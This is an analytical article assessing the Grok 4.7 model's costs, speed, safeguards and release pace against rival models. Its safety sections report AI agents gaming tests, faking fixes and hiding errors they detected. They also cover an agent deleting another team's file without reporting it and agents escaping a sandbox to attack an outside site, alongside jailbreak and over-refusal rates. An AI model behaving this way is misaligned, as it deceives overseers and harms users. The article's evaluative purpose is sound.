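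Compacting earlier saves money but gives the model more chances to forget something. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step job, compacting at 195,000 tokens instead of 400,000 raises the number of compactions from 14 to 39. If each summary has a 99 percent chance of keeping a fact, the chance that the fact survives them all falls from 87 to 68 percent. Whether the saving is worth it depends on which facts are lost. Forgetting that the payment page is not at fault might waste a few steps, but forgetting a client's instruction not to touch a live database could cost far more than the saving.

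OpenRouter's figures suggest that some customers send requests long enough to be charged the higher prices. With 90.3 percent of input cached, the average input price would be about 65 cents if every prompt were short. Kharisma reports an actual average 15 percent higher, which implies that about 15 percent of input tokens were in long requests. The average output price was only 2 percent above $6. We would expect this pattern if long requests were rare but each contained a lot of input.

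### The Intelligence Index and its bill

Artificial Analysis runs models through the same set of tests for its Intelligence Index and records what each run costs. In early September the set had ten tests, ranging from office projects and terminal jobs to physics problems and factual questions. The company divides the cost of each test by its number of tasks, then averages the results, giving more weight to the tests that count for more in the score (Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*). According to its methodology, it also uses live measurements of how often a model's input is cached, so a published cost can change without a new run.

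On version 4.3.2 of the index, Grok 4.7 at xhigh cost $3.74 per task, while Grok 4.6 at high, its default setting, cost $1.86. According to second-hand reports, which are less certain than the cost figures, Grok 4.7 scored 46 and Grok 4.6 scored 44, and Grok 4.7 produced 240 million output tokens over the whole run, compared with a median of 94 million.

With the 47 percent rise at equal effort, Grok 4.7 would cost roughly $2.73 per task at high effort, and moving to xhigh adds another 37 percent. The monthly bill for a firm that runs 10,000 such tasks would rise from $18,600 to about $27,300, or to $37,400 at xhigh.

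Twice the money buys only two more points on a 100-point scale, but that figure is an average over ten tests and can hide a large gain on a few of them. Grok 4.7 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on long terminal jobs, for instance, so the extra cost may be easy to justify for a firm that needs those, though probably not for one that wants answers to short questions.

Digital Matters attributes the higher cost to the extra output tokens, but that is probably only part of the explanation. When Artificial Analysis later ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh on a newer version of the index, the model produced 79.9 million output tokens and read 4.55 billion input tokens. At the standard rates, the output costs $479. The input costs $2,275 even if all of it was cached, which is over four-fifths of the total. Output would have been a larger share of the cost in the September version, which contained more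 short questions. But a model that writes twice as much in an agent's task usually takes more steps too, which adds to the input.

### Scores from different versions of the index

Grok 4.6's scores show how little a number from one version says about a number from another.

| When and which version | Grok 4.6's score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| August, an earlier version 4 | 61 | $0.84 |
| September, version 4.3.2 | 44 | $1.86 at high |
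| Early December, version 5.0.2 | 31 at xhigh | $4.68 |

Grok 4.6's score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced tests that the best models had nearly mastered with harder and longer ones, dropping some of Grok 4.6's strongest tests. In August, Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.6 in the top two on a customer service test for a simulated bank and level with the leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.4 percent. Version 4.3 of the index replaced the bank test and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Grok 4.6 scores about 20 percent.

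Grok 4.7's 46 therefore doesn't show a decline from Grok 4.6's 61. It also isn't comparable with scores on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October with most of its weight on private tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led that version with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the same as Grok 4.7 in September, but on a different set of tests.

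Grok 4.7's rank among its rivals in September is harder to determine because SpaceXAI left the index out of its launch table. The last ranking before the launch that used a single version of the index is from August, when Grok 4.6 was tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Opus 5. They may no longer have been tied once the tests changed. Sol scores 37 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well ahead of Grok 4.6 and about level with Grok 4.7, so some of Grok 4.7's gain may only have restored the position Grok 4.6 held before the tests became harder.

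SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models", and the list prices support this. For what customers would actually pay, the claim holds against Opus 5 at max on CursorBench 4.0 and reportedly comes close on AA-Briefcase, but it doesn't hold against Fable 5.1 in the November coding runs.

### What "fast" can mean

A model's speed has at least three measures, and a customer may care about only one. Output speed is the number of tokens the model produces per second. The delay before the first token of the answer includes any time the model spends reasoning first. The time to finish a task depends on both, as well as how many tokens and steps the model needs and how long its tools take to run.

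Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 in early December at 76 tokens per second at high and xhigh effort, 72 at medium and 85 at low. At xhigh, it took about 25 seconds to start answering. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 runs at the same speed, which would make 76 tokens per second a reasonable estimate for the new model at high and xhigh effort.

At that speed, Grok 4.7 would be "twice as fast" as comparable models if they ran at about 38 tokens per second. The claim is plausible but unproven until someone tests Grok 4.7 alongside Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

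A high output speed helps most in conversation, where a person reads the text as it arrives, although a 25-second wait at the start can still make the reply feel slow. An agent has some delay at every step, and even an average of five seconds adds more than eight minutes to a 100-step job.

For long jobs, the number of tokens a model writes can matter more than its speed. Grok 4.6 at xhigh took 12.8 minutes per task on the newer version of the index, slightly longer than the median of 11.7 minutes for comparable models. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing output tokens by output speed, so at 76 tokens per second, Grok 4.6 wrote about 58,000 tokens per task. A model that runs at the same speed as Grok 4.6 but writes twice as many tokens would take 25.6 minutes.

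The fast variant could bring the time back down to 12.8 minutes. But the customer would pay for twice as many output tokens at twice the price each, so output would cost four times the original amount.

Even that calculation overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the time that tools take. If an agent spends 20 minutes generating text and 10 minutes running the online shop's tests, doubling the output speed cuts the job from 30 minutes to 20, so the customer pays double to finish in a third less time. The higher price may make sense when a programmer is waiting for the result, but not when the job runs overnight.

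Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.1 took nearly the same time to finish the November coding runs, the best available comparison of Grok 4.7's finishing time with a rival's. Grok 4.7 used many more tokens per task, so it had to handle about two and a half times as many per minute to keep pace. That rate fits SpaceXAI's description of a fast model, though most of the tokens were probably old history that it could read quickly from the cache.

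## Misuse safeguards and cheating on tasks

A model can refuse every request for help with a weapon and still fake the result of a coding job, so a buyer needs evidence both that it refuses to help people do harm and that it works honestly when nobody is watching. SpaceXAI published figures on Grok 4.7's refusal to help people do harm. The main evidence on its honesty is an outside test in which it came second to last.

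### What a refusal costs legitimate users

Many requests in security and biology are dual-use, meaning they help an attacker as much as a defender. The owner of the online shop might ask an agent to look for ways into the shop's customer database so that a developer can close them. A thief could make the same request in the same words, so a stricter rule would block more owners as well as more thieves.

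Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters because most people who make security requests have honest reasons. Suppose a model receives 10,000 such requests, 100 of them risky, and its safeguards block 97 of the risky ones. If they also block 1 percent of the legitimate requests, that adds 99 refusals, so about half of all refusals are mistakes. At 0.1 percent, only about ten legitimate requests are refused. A model that refused everything would block all 100 risky requests, but also all 9,900 legitimate ones.

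SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.7's new safeguards limit misuse while "rarely" blocking legitimate security work. It calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested on refusals and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On HackerBench v0.3, the company's own test of risky and malicious cyber requests, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3 percent of risky dual-use prompts. SpaceXAI gives no figure for how often the model blocks legitimate security work.

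SpaceXAI also gives some security partners invite-only access to the model's "red-team capabilities", meaning its ability to simulate attacks for defence research. This eases the trade-off for those partners, because the company knows who they are, but not for small firms without an invitation.

### HackerBench and LatchBio's benchmark

According to SpaceXAI's August card for Grok 4.6, HackerBench combines hacking exercises in a closed environment with requests the model should refuse and harmless tasks it should complete. Each model runs with its provider's standard safeguards. SpaceXAI reported these results on version 0.2.

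| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

Grok 4.6 fulfilled far fewer risky requests than its rivals, with no visible harm to legitimate users. But SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse. If OpenAI deliberately permits some security work that SpaceXAI forbids, its model loses points for following OpenAI's policy. The refusal rates of zero on harmless tasks are also less precise than they look. GPT-5.5's rate of 1.1 percent would fit one refusal in about 90 tasks. With a set of that size, a model that refused none could still have a true refusal rate of around 3 percent.

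Grok 4.7's 3.3 percent and Grok 4.6's 6.9 percent come from different versions of the test. SpaceXAI's announcement has no version 0.3 scores for Grok 4.6 or any rival, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 came first on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, with a score of 62.4 percent. It presents the score as evidence that the model both helps with harmless tasks and refuses dangerous ones, but doesn't report the two separately. If the score were a plain average of the two rates, a model that refused 95 percent of dangerous requests and helped with 30 percent of harmless ones would get about 62 percent. A far more dangerous model, which refused only 30 percent of dangerous requests and helped with 95 percent of harmless ones, would get the same score. A top score of 62.4 percent also implies that every model tested fell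 well short of a perfect score.

### The missing model card

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, which sets out a model's test results and known risks. SpaceXAI does not appear to have published one for Grok 4.7. The launch announcement doesn't link to one, and the company's latest card seems to be for Grok 4.6.

SpaceXAI has been late with safety documents before. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a system card. The news site Forkast made the same complaint about Grok 4.5 this summer, though SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as the model's release, and five days later SpaceXAI corrected several of its results, including those for HackerBench and self-harm. The Grok 4.7 announcement has two paragraphs on safety, which give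 outsiders much less to examine than a model card does.

The Grok 4.6 card is therefore the nearest detailed record, and its results are mixed.

| Test in the Grok 4.6 card | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Most sensitive dual-use biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Standard jailbreaks that succeeded | 0.73% | 0.04% |
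| StrongREJECT jailbreaks that succeeded | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Grok 4.6 improved on the first four rows and got worse on the last three, although most of the rates are low. The perfect scores in biology and chemistry cover only dangerous requests. Those test sets also include harmless requests, but the card doesn't report how many of them the model refused. The increase from 83.3 to 90.7 percent in the third row makes misuse harder but also turns away more people with a good reason to ask, since SpaceXAI describes the requests in that row as "non-malicious".

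These results may not carry over to Grok 4.7, which has a new base model and new safeguards. A larger base model could also contain more dangerous knowledge. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) commits the company to reducing the risk that its models help someone cause serious harm, and it sets the thresholds for dangerous knowledge used in the cards. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below those thresholds but made no such statement about Grok 4.7 in its announcement.

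The cards' coverage has also changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, organized its safety tests around two risks, malicious use and loss of control. The August card replaced loss of control with a short chapter on behaviour, covering honesty and flattery. It does not report how often Grok 4.6 cheats on tasks.

### Outside tests of chemical and biological safeguards

Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for security and safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its results, on 1 December. It includes tests of how well 54 models' safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A model's score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

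| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The table gives a standard for judging Grok 4.7's safeguards but doesn't measure them, because all three models in it date from November. It also suggests reading developers' own jailbreak scores with caution. SpaceXAI reported that 0.04 percent of standard jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.6, while even GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards failed 35 times as often in Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan collects its attacks through public competitions with prize money, and they are probably harder to resist than a company's standard set, so the difference doesn't show that Grok 4.6 is safer.

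A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a substantial risk, since attackers can try again. At 2.9 percent per attempt, 15 independent attempts would have a 36 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Developers therefore also need ways to spot and block a user who keeps trying.

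### Gray Swan's cheating test

The tracker's reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

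A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
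| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated 3.6 times as often as Opus 5, which was already on sale when Grok 4.7 came out, and 12 times as often as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released the same month. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also did much better than Grok 4.7, but that comparison is a little unfair because they came out about two months later.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model in SpaceXAI's launch table, cheated in 12.6 percent of 475 runs in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Those were cybersecurity tasks, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's. The institute tested five models, none of them Grok models, and most didn't admit to cheating when asked.

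With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Grok 4.7's would be at most roughly 30 to 70 percent, if it had always cheated in half the scenarios and never in the others. The gap between the two models is therefore far too large to be chance. Grok 4.7's place among the worst few models is less certain, because that widest range includes both Gemini 3.8 Flash and the worst open-weight model.

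### How far the result carries

Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that offer a tempting shortcut, and many real tasks don't, so Grok 4.7's score of 50.9 percent doesn't mean it would fake half of a customer's work. If one job in 20 offered one, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would cheat on about 25 of every 1,000 jobs, compared with about two for Opus 5.5.

The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in certain situations is easier to manage than one that cheats unpredictably everywhere, because a firm can avoid using it in those situations. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can compare them with their own work.

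The results of any test of this kind depend on its setup. In a post about its own audits of model behaviour, Anthropic warns that differences between models may partly reflect which setups the testers happened to find. It adds that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Such a model would probably cheat less during the test, so its score would understate how much it cheats.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes its work harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One sign of independence is that an Nvidia model did worst in Gray Swan's test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, even though Nvidia is its partner on 12 new benchmarks.

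TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI and five other companies for comment, and InternetUA's version of the report includes no reply from any of them. SpaceXAI may have a good explanation, such as a fault in one of the environments, but it doesn't seem to have given one publicly.

### A faked fix in a long job

Suppose the online shop's test for duplicate emails always places its order under the name Test User. The agent can't find the cause of the duplicates, so it adds a line that blocks the second email whenever the customer has that name. The test passes, but real customers still get two emails.

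This kind of cheating is well known. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the nonprofit AI safety institute MIRI, describes agents that write the expected answers into their code to pass automated tests. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of agents that could look up a finished fix in a later version of the same software.

A developer reviewing a ten-minute job reads a dozen changed lines and notices the odd condition immediately. In a ten-hour job, the agent might add the same line at step 12 of 400, then build a refund system that assumes each order produces one email. The developer receives 3,000 changed lines and a report that every test passes. By then the false fix is harder to find, and removing it means redoing later work.

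Long jobs also give an agent more opportunities to cheat. If it fakes a result at 2 percent of the points where it could, a job with 20 such points has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one fake.

There is some evidence that harder tasks also make cheating more likely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and linked some tasks into chains to imitate longer work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, probably because a shortcut is more attractive when a model can't find an honest solution. SpaceXAI sells Grok 4.7 for this kind of long, difficult work.

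### What cheating does to self-checking

SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.7 "checks its own work more carefully" could be true despite Gray Swan's result. The agent in the shop may have run the test five times and confirmed that it passed. But it didn't check whether customers would get one email, which is what the developer wanted to know.

In the earlier example of self-review, an agent's first draft was right half the time, its check caught 80 percent of wrong drafts, and honest second attempts raised the success rate to 70 percent. Suppose the agent disguises half the faults it finds instead of trying again. The success rate falls to 60 percent. More seriously, 20 jobs in every 100 now contain an error that the agent detected and hid. A better check would increase that number if the agent kept hiding half the faults it found.

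Cheating can also inflate test scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on hacking exercises and found that they passed 41.5 percent of tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Gray Swan's result makes it more plausible that cheating explains why SpaceXAI's terminal score for Grok 4.7 is higher than Artificial Analysis's, though only a count of the attempts disqualified for cheating could confirm this.

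Adding more agents, as Grok Bot does, may not stop cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A reviewing agent should therefore reject a faked fix and also remove it from the shared history.

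The most serious known case involved OpenAI, whose models now have the lowest cheating rates. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to beat the test's scorer. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

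Customers can reduce the risk, whichever model they use. Telling an agent not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. Changing the environment may work better. In Thaman's tests, simple measures to close loopholes removed 88 percent of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks completed. The shop's developer could keep the tests where the agent can't edit them and add a second, hidden set that uses a different customer name in every order.

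## Release pace and distance from the leading models

Grok 4.7's faults would matter less to a long-term customer if SpaceXAI replaced its models every few weeks and each new one came closer to the leading models. That seemed to be happening in the summer of 2026. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, 35 and 40 days apart. The company's list of announcements (SpaceXSI, 2026) dates Grok 4.5 to 16 July, but Axios reported that programmers could use it on 8 July.

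### What changed in each release

| Release | Base model | Gain on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | New, 1.5 trillion parameters | 16 points over Grok 4.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5's, with further training | 5 points over Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | New, reportedly 2.1 trillion parameters | About 2 points over Grok 4.6, on a harder version |

Musk said Grok 4.5 was three times the size of its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI kept the same base model and trained it for longer. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists three additions: model-written material on reasoning and technical concepts, engineering data, and an improved optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

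A new base model takes more work because it has to be trained from scratch. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. If the original run covered 40 trillion tokens and the further training covered 4 trillion, a model 40 percent larger trained on the full 40 trillion would need 14 times as much computing as the further training did. The company then has to repeat the later stages, because the new model lacks the behavior that the old one learned through reinforcement learning.

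The extra effort doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain. As a rough rule, each doubling in size brings a similar improvement. Grok 4.5's tripling in size was about 1.6 doublings, while Grok 4.7 grew by only about half a doubling.

Part of the summer's progress came from spending more on each task. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.31 per index task for Grok 4.5 in July and $0.84 for Grok 4.6 in August, though headline prices were the same. On the September version of the index, Grok 4.7 at the xhigh setting cost twice as much as Grok 4.6 at high.

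Grok 4.7 gave a smaller share of wrong answers than Grok 4.5 on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, but this improvement counts for little in the index. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.5's accuracy at 52 percent and its hallucination rate at 54 percent, so about a third of the answers it gave were wrong. For Grok 4.7 the share was about a quarter, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

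### Musk's dates and promises

Musk had been promoting Grok 4.7 since late July, according to BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing*. He reportedly implied a release around 22 August, though that date is less certain than the later ones. Around the launch of Grok 4.6, he said the next model should arrive in three to four weeks, Axios reported, which meant 2 to 9 September. In early September he said it was ten days away, or about 12 September, according to The Standard. On the 12th he asked for a few more days, and the model came out nine days later.

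Grok 4.7 came out 12 to 19 days later than Musk's mid-August estimate. That is a short delay for a new base model, and the reported reason, that the model stopped too early on hard problems, was a good one. But it also means that Musk's dates aren't reliable enough for a customer to plan a project around.

His forecasts of its ability changed more. In mid-August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", but within days he softened this to "a good chance". He also said he would be surprised if any model beat it at real-world engineering, according to The Standard. On 14 September, a week before the launch, he put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5.0 and said its handling of images and other media still needed work, according to *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

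The last forecast was the accurate one, since Grok 4.7 nearly tied with Opus 5 on CursorBench 4.0. The engineering prediction was wrong for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led on two of SpaceXAI's three coding tests, and apparently for electrical engineering, where GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored higher. Musk probably knew much more by September, when he had a nearly finished model to judge.

### The rivals' calendar

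| Period in 2026 | SpaceXAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 July | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1, Kimi K3 |
| 17 July to 6 August | | Claude Opus 5 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | |
| By 9 September | | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| Rest of September | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 (day uncertain) |
| October | | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November | | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon |

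Some of these dates only bound when a model launched. Opus 5, for example, was not in the top three in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published on 17 July. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first with 63 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were available by 27 October and may have launched earlier than the row suggests.

Grok 4.5 didn't stay in fourth place because July was crowded with competing models. Within eight days of Grok 4.5's launch, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Kimi K3 scored 57, both above Grok 4.5's 54.

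### How many weeks behind

One way to measure the distance is to find the earliest rival model that matches Grok 4.7's score on a test and count the days between the two releases. The test can be newer than the rival, since a model released in July can be run on a test written in September, but both scores must come from the same version of the test.

In August, Grok 4.6 tied on the Intelligence Index with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released widely on 9 July. Fable 5 scored slightly higher and was already available on 8 July, so Grok 4.6 was at least 35 days behind. The gap was less than four months, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had no Fable model at the top of its ranking on 17 April.

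The same comparison is unreliable for Grok 4.5 because the index changed after April. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shared first place that month with 57 points, so Grok 4.5's score of 54 appears to put it nearly three months behind. But by Artificial Analysis's later count, only two companies had a model above 50 in early June, so at least one of April's three leaders must have lost more than six points when the tests or the grading changed.

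Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index again on 4 September, before Grok 4.7 came out. It added tests of office projects and long documents and dropped a science test that the best models had mastered. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through the summer's launches. Because of these changes, individual tests are a better guide than the index for Grok 4.7.

| Test | Early rival at or near Grok 4.7's score | Time behind |
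|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 74 days |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, within a point | About 74 days |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 74 days |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 46 to 66 days |
| EEBench | GPT-6 Astra, reportedly | At least 12 days |
| Harvey's legal test | None in SpaceXAI's table | Ahead |

On coding and clinical work, Grok 4.7 was roughly seven to eleven weeks behind the leading models. Most of these gaps are minimums, because an older model that SpaceXAI left out might have reached the same score earlier. Fable 5 is a likely candidate on CursorBench, since it scored half a point higher than Opus 5 on version 3.2.

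Public release dates also don't show when a model was first used. Axios reported that OpenAI had first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, so that model existed before 9 July. In June, Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* described a private test of Grok 4.5 at the two companies.

The lag differs between tests partly because companies train for different work. Grok models had led on Harvey's legal test since July, when Grok 4.5 scored 12.9 percent and Fable 5 scored 11.3. The lag also depends on how quickly the leaders are improving. A two-point deficit is a lag of two months if the best score rises by one point a month, but six days if it rises by ten.

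### Catching up until August

SpaceXAI gained on its rivals between spring and August. On the July index, Grok 4.3 was 22 points behind the leader, Fable 5, and Grok 4.5 was six points behind. Grok 4.5's gap grew to seven points after Opus 5 came out and Artificial Analysis adjusted its grading, and Grok 4.6 then cut the gap to two.

SpaceXAI's own launch tables allow a rough check for September. The table below shows the new Grok's score minus that of Anthropic's latest Fable model, which was Fable 5 in August and Fable 5.1 in September.

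| Test | Grok 4.6's lead in August | Grok 4.7's lead in September | Same version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | −4.1 points | +1.0 | Yes |
| Harvey's legal test | +4.5 points | +12.9 | Apparently |
| AA-Briefcase | +3 Elo | −21 | No |
| GDPval | +12 Elo | −40 | Unclear |
| CursorBench | −0.6 points | −5.5 | No |
| Terminal-Bench | −8.1 points | −19.9 | No |

Grok's position improved on the two tests that appear to have stayed the same and worsened on four others. The four declines may come from changes to the tests, since a new version can widen the gap between two models that haven't changed, as CursorBench 4.0 did with Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.

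The unchanged tests are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that Anthropic's scores on them did not improve. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 70 percent on DeepSWE, where Grok caught up, and Anthropic's score on the legal test fell. Harder tests leave the leaders more room to pull ahead, and they are closer to the long jobs for which SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7. Overall, the September figures suggest that SpaceXAI was keeping pace with the leaders rather than still closing the gap.

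Artificial Analysis's coding results also fit this pattern. On the version of the tests in use at launch, Grok 4.7 reportedly cut SpaceXAI's gap to Fable 5.1 from about 18 points to nine. On November's harder version, it trailed Fable 5.1 by ten points and the new Fable 5.2 by 16, so Anthropic had regained much of the lead it lost in September.

### Grok 4.7 in December

SpaceXAI had not announced a successor by 6 December, 76 days after Grok 4.7 came out. That is already almost twice the previous interval.

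On 14 September, Musk said that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish its base training that week and begin reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Grok 4.7 wasn't out yet, so SpaceXAI was building the two models in parallel. The intervals between its summer releases therefore don't show how long any one model took to make.

Eight weeks later, on 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that he blamed the delay partly on the company's decision to replace JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with its own systems in C and C++. The company had also revised the worked examples that the model learns to imitate.

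By late November, Grok 4.8 was reportedly in testing but had no public price, benchmark result or release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). A teaser image with a pale "9" then started a rumour of a launch on 9 December. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) stresses that the company hasn't confirmed the rumour.

Musk also doesn't seem to expect Grok 4.8 to take the lead. Asked how it compares with Opus 5.5, he reportedly answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. In September he had said that Grok 4.9, two releases after Grok 4.7, might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, the leading models at the time, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything.

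Those models have since lost their lead as well. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, led by Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon followed with a score of 50. Grok 4.7 would have to score 15 points more than Grok 4.6 to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on that version. In September, it scored about two points more than Grok 4.6. The difference could be larger on the new tests, which include more long jobs, but it probably wouldn't reach 15 points.

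In the same update, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from three points to 12 because the tests changed, so no gap should be read too literally. Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one continuous scale and is a better tool for comparing successive Grok releases.

On some tasks, Grok 4.7 is still close to newer models. In November it scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on Vals AI's version of the legal test. In coding, it was seven points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its competitors now include a model that companies can run on their own machines.

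### Evidence that people use it

Other companies now add new Grok models to their products faster. GitHub Copilot added Grok 4.5 20 days after its release, Grok 4.6 after two days and Grok 4.7 on release day. SpaceXAI also separately announced Grok 4.6 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, all within two weeks of its launch. As of 14 October, it had listed no such announcements for Grok 4.7. The company may have stopped announcing cloud releases separately, since the launch post already promised cloud access.

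Availability doesn't show how many people chose Grok 4.7. Individual accounts help a little, but those Osmani described are about the older Grok 4.5, which programmers used to build an iPhone app and to remove a styling library from a project, with good results and a few errors. SpaceXAI's launch post for Grok 4.7 gives no user count. Even a subscriber count would be a poor measure of demand for the model, because a subscription introduced on 12 October combines Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium.

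In early October, Musk reportedly said that most requests to Grok Bot were simple and that a very fast variant of Grok 4.8 would answer them. If most requests are simple, many customers may never notice a ten-point deficit on multi-hour coding jobs.

### What a faster schedule can achieve

In a July post quoted in Basenor's *Grok's Rise, Explained in 5 Points* (2026), Musk wrote that Grok "seems to be accelerating the fastest", at least for the time being. Frequent releases plausibly helped. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to write training examples for Grok 4.6, so each model can help build the next. Frequent releases also expose faults sooner, and programmers using Cursor give the company a steady supply of realistic tasks. The software rewrite that delayed Grok 4.8 could speed up later models.

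More frequent releases do less to narrow Grok's gap with the leading models if each release is still two months behind. Suppose the leading score rises by three points a month and every new Grok matches the leading score from two months earlier. Grok is then six points behind at launch. The gap grows to nine points before the next release if releases are monthly, and to 13.5 if they are two and a half months apart. Each release brings the gap back to six points, and only a shorter lag would bring it lower.

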